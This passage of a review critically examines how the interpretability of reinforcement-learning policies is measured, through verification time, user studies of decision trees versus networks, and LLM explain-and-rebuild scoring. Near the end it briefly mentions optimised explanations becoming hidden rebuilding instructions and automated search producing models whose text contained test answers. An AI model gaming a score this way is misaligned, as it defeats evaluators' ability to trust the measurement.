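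### The verification test

Computational interpretability holds that an interpretable policy is one that a computer can analyse quickly. If so, policies that score well on time and size should also be quick to verify. Kohler and colleagues tested this with questions about regions of states. For the spacecraft, one might ask whether the policy would push the craft downwards in any state close to the ground. If a solver proves that there is no such state, the policy can't make that mistake.

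Writing questions that cover every risk is hard, so they generated 500 random ones for each task. Each question specified a range of states and a range of actions. They timed only the cases in which the solver proved that no state in the specified range led to an action in the specified range, since ruling out a danger requires such a proof. Verification time grew exponentially as the networks became less interpretable by either measure.

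They ran this test only on networks, to avoid comparing different verification software, so the result can't confirm that the measures rank trees and networks correctly against each other. Even among networks, it is weak evidence about human understanding. A network with more weights takes longer to run, takes up more space and is harder to verify, so all three would rise together whether or not any of them reflects what people find difficult.

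### Citations in place of readers

Kohler and colleagues say that their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of user studies. They didn't test any readers. They compared their results with earlier findings that people understand trees more easily than models built on equations, and that a model's size affects how interpretable people find it. That literature concerns classifiers, and one of the works they list as user studies, Freitas's 2014 paper, is subtitled "a position paper". They also note that their results fit Lipton's remark about deep trees and compact networks. But they designed the measures to represent his two definitions, so the agreement shows only that the measures work as designed.

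The same problem appears in later work. Ringer and Tokic, whose pruning method shrinks tree policies, write that human-subject studies have consistently found trees more interpretable than neural policies. They cite Freitas's position paper and Lipton's essay. Lipton reports no experiment with readers, and his remark about deep trees counts against the claim. The claim may be true, but these two works don't establish it. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that user studies are still needed.

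*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already noted that an earlier method for building tree policies lacked human experiments, so it was unclear to what extent those policies were more interpretable to people.

Experiments by Slack and colleagues give some independent support for using time to compare trees with each other, but much less for using it to compare a tree with a network, because operation count predicted people's accuracy only for trees.

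### People working through a policy

Silva and colleagues tested interpretability with only 15 participants. Each participant received a decision tree, a decision list and a neural network as policies for balancing a pole on a cart. They worked out each policy's action in five states, then rated how interpretable and usable it was. They rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with both.

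The participants worked with a simplified network, not one that had learned the task. The researchers simplified its weights to make the arithmetic easy and removed the nonlinear functions at its units. A network without those functions is a linear model, so the experiment compared a tree and a list with a simple linear calculation. A full network would probably have done worse. When the participants saw one afterwards, they said they would have given up. The paper reports ratings and times but not how many actions the participants got right, so we don't know whether the faster readers were also more accurate.

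A larger study asked whether the format of a policy matters when its content stays the same. Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, first reported it, and Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, published the peer-reviewed version. The policy drove a simulated car on a three-lane highway. It was a full tree of depth three, with seven tests and eight leaves, from a collection of trees that people had written. The 231 participants, recruited online, each saw it in one of four formats:

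- a tree diagram
- a paragraph generated from the tree with a template
- a simplified and indented version of that text
- a program made of if-else statements

Participants first watched the car drive for a minute. Then they saw four clips of eight seconds each and predicted what the car would do next, choosing from five options. They rated their confidence in each answer. Afterwards they repeated the four predictions with the explanation in front of them. The main score was

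$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_i^{\text{after}}\,\delta_i^{\text{after}} - \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_i^{\text{before}}\,\delta_i^{\text{before}}$$

where δ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the participant's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. Someone who was wrong with a confidence of 0.6 and then right with a confidence of 0.8 gains 1.4 points on that question.

Participants got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right with the tree diagram than with the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than with the basic text. On the main score, they did 2.5 points better with the tree and 1.4 points better with the program than with the simplified text. But they rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than either, and found the program harder to use than all the other formats. One participant complained that the program made them "second guess" their first answer.

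Computing experience made a difference, though it is less clear how much. The 2022 version reports that participants with little experience predicted better from the simplified text than from the tree, by about 2.2 points. That can't be right if the tree was 2.5 points ahead overall, because 185 of the 231 participants reported no computing experience. The other 46 would have had to score about 21 points higher with the tree, and the scale spans only 16. The 2024 version refers to "relative" scores, which suggests that inexperience reduced the tree's advantage without reversing it. More experienced participants also had a weaker preference for text over the program.

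All four formats described the same policy, so the study shows that a diagram can present a small tree better than a paragraph can. It didn't compare trees with networks, linear models or ensembles. Every participant received some explanation before the second round, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from practice. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023), an earlier version of the 2024 paper, adds that people might come to prefer a different format after using it for longer, and might judge explanations differently if a real car were involved.

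The result also shows that Kohler and colleagues' measures leave out the effect of format. Unfolding turns a tree into an if-else program, the format that participants found hardest to use. A diagram of the same tree contains the same tests and requires the same comparisons, so neither running time nor the size of the unfolded program can explain why the diagram was easier to use.

### Newer studies of distilled policies

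Recent papers have begun to include human studies, but their designs don't always isolate the effect of the tree. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) distil policies for Atari games and other tasks into decision trees, linear regressions and logistic regressions. In one part of their human study, participants see states from a game and the interpretable policy, and work out which action the policy would take. This tests simulatability directly, but participants see no competing model, so even a high score wouldn't show that the tree was easier to follow than another model.

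In the other part, participants watch pairs of clips, one of the original policy and one of the interpretable policy, and rate how much they trust each player's decisions. They can do this without reading the policy, so a tree's rating could reflect how well it plays rather than how clear its tests are. In the paper, trees generally match the original policy better and earn more reward than the other two kinds of model, but these results don't measure how well people understand them.

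The tests in these trees may also be hard to interpret. A neural network first compresses the screen into 16 numbers, which are the trees' inputs. A reader can check whether a number is above a threshold without knowing what it represents in the game.

A test of comprehension should also use a policy that chooses different actions in the states shown. In the recorded games of Ms. Pac-Man, one of the three original policies always took the same action, so a tree with a single leaf could copy it perfectly, and anybody could predict its next move after seeing a few.

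Qian and colleagues credit the comprehension task to a 2025 protocol by Kohler and co-authors. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) describes the same two tasks and gives the same credit. If this refers to the work on unfolded programs, the credit is misleading, because that method was meant to avoid human participants.

### Explaining a policy and rebuilding it

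Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, test whether a policy survives translation into ordinary language. Their procedure applies to policies written as programs:

1. A language model reads the program and explains it in plain words, without going through it line by line.
2. Another language model checks that the explanation contains no programming jargon. If it does, the first one tries again.
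3. A third language model reads only the explanation and a description of the programming language, and writes a new program.
4. The researchers compare how the original and the new program behave.

Step 3 runs five times, and only the best of the five new programs counts. The rules for the explanation prevent a language model from listing a neural network's weights one by one, which would allow the network to be rebuilt perfectly without anyone understanding it.

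The 2023 paper measures the behaviour of the rebuilt programs, although Kohler and colleagues describe this method as measuring perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text.

To test the score, Bashir and colleagues made programs deliberately harder to understand. They began with ten standard programming problems, such as sorting a list, and compared clear solutions with winning entries from a contest for unreadable code. GPT-4 rebuilt all the clear programs and none of the unreadable ones. Length alone wouldn't have given this ranking, since in the paper's printed example the clear version has 13 lines and the unreadable one has four.

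They then used MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources, train units and fight. They took 20 computer-written policies and added lines that had no effect on play. They compared the originals with the rebuilt programs in three ways: how often the two chose the same action, how often they got the same result against ten opponents, and how much they differed in the units they built and the resources they gathered.

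| Program compared with the original | Same action | Same result | Difference in units and resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt from the original | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| Rebuilt after adding 10 useless lines | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Rebuilt after adding 23 useless lines | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Another of the 20 policies, picked at random | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.42 |

The scores fell as the programs got longer, as Bashir and colleagues had predicted. In the last row, with 23 useless lines, the rebuilt program was no more like the original than a randomly chosen policy was. Scores for ten policies written by people also fell, but less steeply.

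This part of the experiment doesn't show that the score is better than counting lines, because a line count would rank the three versions the same way. It also assumes that useless lines make a program harder for people to understand. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it with people, and they still regard user studies as the gold standard.

They also note that a program that is clear to a language model may not be clear to a beginner who wants to learn from the policy, since the model may know more about strategy games. They warn against training policies to get a high score, because the explanations could then turn into hidden instructions for building the policy. Singh and colleagues later had a similar problem when an automated search produced models whose printed text contained the answers to the tests.

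The experiment didn't include any ordinary decision trees. The method would work on them, because a tree can be written as an if-else program, and it could compare a tree of 30 nodes with one of 3,000. Bashir and colleagues expect oblique trees to be readable only when they are small and the problem has few features, but they didn't score any.

### One action and a whole episode

Most of these tests cover one decision at a time, as if a policy were a classifier. But a reader who can work out every action may still not know what the policy will achieve. For example, when the car is rolling left at the bottom of the valley, the linear policy pushes it left, even though the goal is at the top of the hill on the right. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the action makes sense only over many steps, because the engine is too weak to climb the hill directly and the car has to swing back and forth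 to gain speed. A reader can't learn this from the program alone, because it doesn't include the car's weight or the engine's power.

To follow an episode, a reader has to know how each action changes the state, and a policy doesn't contain that information. When Bastani and colleagues proved that their tree would never lose at simplified Pong, they had to give the solver both the tree and equations for the ball's movement.

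Even with that knowledge, working through an episode by hand takes a long time. Piltaver and colleagues' participants classified animals with small trees. At their speed, choosing the actions for 200 steps of the pole task would take about an hour, not counting the time to calculate how the pole moves. If a reader were as accurate as those participants and made mistakes independently, the chance of getting all 200 actions right would be less than 1%. Not every mistake would matter, but the reader would need to know which ones do.

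Kohler and colleagues checked this by summing the running time over whole episodes, and the trade-offs between interpretability and reward stayed the same. They warn, however, that episode length can depend on the policy. On the pole task, a good policy keeps the pole up for 500 steps and a bad one may drop it after 20, so the bad policy would look far more interpretable because it fails sooner.

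Two policies can also choose the same action most of the time while following quite different strategies. In MicroRTS, this can happen because many actions consist of workers collecting resources. Bashir and colleagues therefore also compared match results and the units built. In the table above, randomly paired policies chose the same action 73% of the time but got the same result in only 62% of matches.

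Programs with different instructions can also behave the same way. One of the rebuilt programs gave a lower priority to training workers than the original did, but the two behaved identically on all three measures. At the start of a game, the player lacks the buildings or resources for anything that would compete with training workers, so the order of the instructions makes no difference. A reader can't see this from the two texts alone without knowing which situations arise in the game.

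A test of whether people understand a policy as a whole must therefore cover more than the next action. Tambwekar and Gombolay describe an earlier study in which participants saw what a policy does in a few critical states, where its choice of action matters most. This made them better at telling which of two policies was superior. In their own experiment, Tambwekar and Gombolay asked participants to predict the next few actions together, and some of the options included consequences, such as crashing into the car ahead. But the predictions covered only a short stretch of driving. Before making them, participants watched a video of the car, which was driven by the same seven-test tree in every condition but reached the finish line in half of the conditions and crashed in the other half.
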